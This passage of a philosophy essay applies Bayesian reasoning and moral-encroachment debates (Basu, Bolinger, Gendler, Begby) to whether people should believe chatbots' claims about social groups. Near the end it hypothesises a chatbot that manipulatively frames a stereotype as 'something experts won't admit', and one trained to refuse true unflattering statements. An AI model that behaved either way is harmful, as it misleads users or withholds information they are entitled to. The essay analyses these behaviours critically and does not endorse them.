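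Measuring reliability properly takes more work, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot 20 false claims that fit stereotypes, and it asserts 12 of them. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate at which it asserts such claims runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. If it also asserts 90 per cent of true claims, the likelihood ratio is between 1.2 and 2.3, and its assertion of a claim should raise Anna's probability from 20 per cent to between 22 and 37 per cent. Twenty claims are therefore enough to rule out treating this system as the reliable one in the first table. The hard part is finding twenty indisputably false claims and repeating the test whenever the company changes the model, which companies and independent testers can do but Anna can't.

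A reader has the least control over whether different chatbots' claims about a group are independent of each other. Companies seldom describe their training text in enough detail for an outsider to tell how much of it two chatbots share. It is safest to count all chatbots as one source unless they cite different data.

Where Anna cannot meet these conditions, she should stay close to her prior. That advice assumes that her prior is reasonable, which is a large assumption about stereotypes. Bayes' rule determines only how far people should move from their priors, so someone who already gives the claim a 60 per cent probability and applies the rule correctly will go to 69 per cent after hearing from the biased system.

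### Whether a prejudiced claim demands more evidence

So far the claim about men has been treated like a claim about trains, except for the system's reliability. Some philosophers think the claim about men needs more evidence because believing it could wrong people if it is false. They call this moral encroachment because, on their view, moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified.

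Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong somebody even if the believer never acts on it. In one of her examples, a waiter hears that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. Basu holds that the waiter has wronged the diner even though he does tip badly, because people care how others think of them and the waiter has treated this man as an instance of a statistic.

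Renée Jorgensen Bolinger distinguishes having high confidence in a claim from accepting it, which means taking it for granted and no longer considering alternatives. In her view, how much evidence acceptance requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A single mistaken assumption may do little harm, but mistakes based on race or sex repeatedly affect the same people, so the harm adds up.

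Daniel's case shows how they add up. Suppose 60 per cent of men hide their feelings, Daniel does not, and he applies for 20 jobs. If each recruiter judged him individually and had a 40 per cent chance of misjudging him, about 8 of the 20 would do so. If every recruiter relies on the generalisation, or on one chatbot that repeats it, all 20 misjudge him. Bolinger wrote about people's inferences, but her argument is stronger when many people consult the same machine.

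A simple calculation shows what higher stakes demand. Suppose wrongly accepting the claim about Daniel costs *c* times as much as wrongly failing to accept it. If its probability is *p*, acceptance has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c* and non-acceptance one of *p*. Acceptance is the better choice only if

*p* > *c* / (*c* + 1)

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a probability of 50 per cent. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent. From a prior of 20 per cent, reaching the lower threshold takes a likelihood ratio of 4, and reaching the higher one takes 36. Even the reliable system, with its ratio of 9, doesn't reach the higher threshold, but two independent systems of that quality would be enough, because their combined ratio is 9 × 9 = 81.

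Evidentialists hold that only evidence bears on whether a belief is justified. They can accept all of this arithmetic but say that it concerns action. In their view, Anna should be 69 per cent confident whatever is at stake, and the stakes determine how she may act on that confidence. Grundmann makes a related point about the patient with the 4,000 pills. High stakes may raise the threshold for believing a doctor, or only the threshold for following the prescription, but either way they do so for every serious treatment, not just the outrageous ones.

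Georgi Gardiner adds that moral encroachment is not needed to explain what is wrong with many of these beliefs. For example, someone might infer that a woman in an office is an administrative assistant from the fact that most women at the firm are. As with Daniel, the statistic supports only "probably". Even someone who believes only that she is probably an assistant may understand the situation poorly in other ways, for instance by giving no thought to why the firm employs women mainly as assistants. Gardiner thinks the belief's moral standing depends on this wider understanding, which simply demanding more evidence would not address.

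Tamar Gendler raises a harder problem. She argues that in a society where race predicts people's jobs, everybody faces an epistemic dilemma. People neglect real information if they refuse to absorb the base rates, meaning how common a trait or job is in each group, but absorbing them also brings associations that take effort to keep in check. In her best-known example, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995 when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, as were many of the club's attendants.

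Evidentialists have a good answer to the example itself. As Franklin told the woman, the attendants wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 90 per cent of the Black men in the building were attendants, and that 1 per cent of attendants and 99 per cent of members and guests were out of uniform. The prior odds that Franklin was an attendant were then 9 to 1. His ordinary clothes have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.99, or 1/99, which lowers the odds to about 0.09, a probability of about 8 per cent. The woman's mistake was to ignore evidence that should have outweighed the base rate, not to follow the base rate too closely.

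This does not resolve the dilemma, because sometimes there is no uniform. If Anna knows only that Daniel is a man, the base rate is her best estimate. She can use it and keep asking about Daniel himself, but Gendler argues that a base rate also affects what people notice, even when they aren't trying to use it. That effect is part of human psychology, so no rule for combining probabilities will remove it.

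I find the evidentialists more convincing about how confident Anna should be, and Bolinger more convincing about when she may stop inquiring. The two positions are compatible if acceptance is a kind of decision. This leaves in dispute Basu's claim that a belief can wrong somebody even when the evidence for it is good and nobody acts on it.

### Reasonable people with prejudiced beliefs

Endre Begby's work on childhood testimony suggests that a person can follow the evidence and arrive at a prejudice. He discusses Nomy Arpaly's example of Solomon, a boy who grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are bad at abstract thinking. Everybody he knows agrees, and he has never met a woman who discusses abstract ideas. Arpaly thinks Solomon would become irrational if he went to university, met brilliant women there and kept his belief. Begby is less sure, because Solomon's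 belief is a generic one, which tolerates exceptions, and Solomon may regard the women at a university as the exceptions one would expect to find there.

Begby also describes how a speaker can weaken contrary evidence before the listener hears it. Suppose somebody tells Solomon that women are bad at abstract thinking and that professors will deny it because they are afraid to tell the truth. If he trusts the speaker, he expects the denial whether or not the claim is true. When a professor does deny it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so he has little reason to change his mind. A warning from somebody he had reason to doubt should have much less effect. A chatbot that called a stereotype "something experts won't admit" could have this effect on a user who had found it reliable about everything else.

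Such a user would be in Solomon's position. She has checked the chatbot's answers about trains, recipes and tax forms, found nine out of ten correct, and has no particular reason to suspect that it is less reliable about stereotypes. If she gives the claim about men a 69 per cent chance of being true, she has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the record she has. Her belief is still badly calibrated, because the system's true record on stereotypes would support only 27 per cent. It would be odd to blame her for not knowing an error rate that only a systematic test could reveal, though she loses that excuse once she learns of the bias. The company that sells the chatbot can run such a test, so it is a better candidate for the responsibility that Sparrow et al. look for.

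### Uncomfortable truths

An obvious objection to extra caution is that some unflattering claims about groups are true. For example, men commit the large majority of murders. A reader who demanded special evidence for every such claim might reject this one, and would then know less about crime than a less cautious reader.

The likelihood ratio does not depend on whether a claim is flattering. A chatbot's word counts for less when the chatbot would probably say the same thing if the claim were false, and this applies equally to "Asians are good at math" and "women are nurturing". The claim that men commit most murders is credible because it is precise and because police and courts in many countries record the sex of offenders, not because of any chatbot's reputation. The claim that men are murderous by nature sounds similar but has no such support.

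Outrage at a claim does not prove it false, and a feeling that a claim is absurd is a poor guide where experts know something that laypeople do not. Grundmann lists true statements that strike most people as absurd. One comes from the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant may switch to the last one. Switching doubles the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but about 85 per cent of people decline to switch.

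A higher threshold for acceptance excludes true beliefs as well as false ones. Imagine 100 claims about groups, each 80 per cent probable. A reader with a 90 per cent threshold accepts none of them, so she avoids about 20 false beliefs but misses about 80 true ones. She loses less than it seems, because she can decline to accept a claim without denying it. She can still call it probable, bet on it, or ask for a study. But she does give up some knowledge to avoid error, so she should lower the threshold where a mistake would harm nobody, or where missing the truth would also hurt the group. A doctor who waits for near-certainty before considering that a disease is more common in one ethnic group may miss the disease in patients who have it.

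Machines can also be too cautious. Suppose a company has trained its chatbot to avoid unflattering statements about groups, so that it asserts only 30 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. When it asserts one, the likelihood ratio is 6, and Anna should go from 20 to 60 per cent. When it declines, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74, and she should drop only to 16 per cent. The refusal mostly reflects the company's policy, so she should check the crime figures if she wants to know who commits murders.
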